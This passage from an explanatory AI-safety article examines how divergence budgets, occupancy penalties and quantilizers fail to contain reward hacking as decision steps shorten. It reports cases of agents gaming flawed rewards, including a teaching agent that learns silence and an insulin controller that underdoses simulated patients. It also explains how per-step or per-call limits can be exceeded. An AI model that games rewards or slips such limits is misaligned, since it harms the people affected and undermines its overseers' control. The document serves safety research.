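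*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens, because these affect everything that follows. It also caps the average divergence up to each point in the response. If this cap is a fifth of the limit per token, the paper's bound on the error falls to a fifth. But a cap on the average still lets the total grow with the length of the response. Both papers aim at stable training, and neither measures whether the resulting model is safer.

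### When a total budget is not enough

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested a budget for how far an agent could diverge from a base policy over a whole episode. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned half the maximum reward.

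The agent used most of its divergence budget early, to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

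A fixed budget of 20 nats for the whole episode didn't prevent the bad behavior. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of its comparisons between conversations. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to a difference between people and a model that imitates them. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out simple behavior that the people would never choose, so it gives that behavior a small probability, which the agent can exploit. They prove that, for an idealized predictor, switching to a nearly reward-maximizing policy can require little divergence, even if the agent then acts for a long time. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody has a practical version yet.

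A total budget also depends on step size when smaller steps mean making new random choices more often. Grouping the same tokens into turns doesn't change the total. Suppose two robot controllers add the same amount of random noise to their commands, and their average commands differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Each decision then adds 0.005 nats to the total, which comes to 0.5 nats over 100 decisions and 5 nats over 1,000, even if the task takes equally long.

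### Similar actions, different states

Small differences between actions can also lead to large differences in results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its flawed reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less. Each dose is close to what the trusted policy would give, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

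Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize differences in the occupancy measure, which is roughly the share of time an agent spends taking each action in each state. The table gives patients' health scores in thousands, where higher is better.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
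| Flawed reward, KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The researchers tuned each method's penalty strength using the true reward, which designers usually don't have. However, occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. Occupancy is a share of time, so making more decisions per second doesn't inflate it, as long as designers convert the discount factor to the new step size. It can still miss states that the agent enters and leaves within a single step.

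A per-step limit may also be unable to separate good surprises from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in four grid worlds: a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the policy trained on the true reward highest, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

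### Quantilizers

A quantilizer instead limits optimization by ranking a trusted distribution of actions by expected utility and choosing at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution could be, for example, what people would do in the same situation. With q = 0.1, the agent would then pick one of the best 10% of actions that people might take. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

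Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers forgot. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

If people cause an average of $2 of damage per action, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20.

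This limit holds for one choice. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes an action from the top tenth five times in a row, and the trusted policy makes each choice independently.

| How the agent chooses, with q = 0.1 | Chance of harm |
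|---|---|
| Follows the trusted policy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Picks a whole plan from the top tenth of plans | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Picks each of five actions from the top tenth | Certain |

The arithmetic is the same as for divergence. One choice with q = 0.1 can use as much as log 10, or 2.3 nats, and five can use 11.5 nats, a factor of 100,000. If each step caused harm independently of the others, the total would stay within ten times the trusted level. The larger factor comes from harm that depends on a combination of actions.

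Designers could keep the overall factor at 10 by raising q, so that the agent discards fewer actions at each step. Over five steps, q would have to be 0.1^(1/5), or about 0.63. Over 100 steps, it would have to be about 0.98, so the agent could discard only the worst 2% of actions at each step and would hardly improve on the trusted policy.

Choosing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats a complete policy as one action and uses between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts per task. The top 1% of 380 attempts is about four, which is very little to learn from. A language model could generate plans instead, but the agent would then have to predict each plan's outcome before choosing.

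In all three of Carey's tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the flawed reward. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. The theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, and it covers only exact quantilizers, whereas Carey's were neural networks that approximated the best attempts.

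Another approach is to assume more about the harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* replaces the unknown harm of a plan with an unknown penalty at each step, and gives an efficient method for finding the best whole policy under that assumption. The method can account for a harmful combination of actions only if the state records enough about the earlier actions.

### What can be converted

The table gives the conversions for steps that become ten times shorter while the task takes equally long.

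| Setting per step | New value | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | γ^0.1 | Step lengths vary |
| Failure probability p | 1 − (1 − p)^0.1 | Failures share a cause |
| Cost for time in danger | A tenth as much per step | Danger falls between observations |
| Cost for a single event | No change | An event within a step leaves no trace |
| Probability θ of obeying a stop | θ^0.1, or no change | The conversion doesn't fit the harm |
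| Divergence limit κ | κ/10 | Finer control adds divergence |
| Quantilizer fraction q | q^0.1 | The agent barely improves on the trusted policy |

Limits on a whole task or a period of time are easier to keep constant than limits per step. But no conversion lets an agent react in the middle of a script, or removes the estimation noise that attainable-utility penalties accumulate over many small steps. Short steps also make exploration harder, even with the right discount.

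The conversions are hardest to apply to language-model agents, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take. An agent limited to ten changes per tool call can make more changes by making more calls, and an agent limited to ten tool calls can make more changes in each call. For the agent with the full disk, a limit on the running total of deleted files would work in both cases, as long as the software counts the deletions itself.
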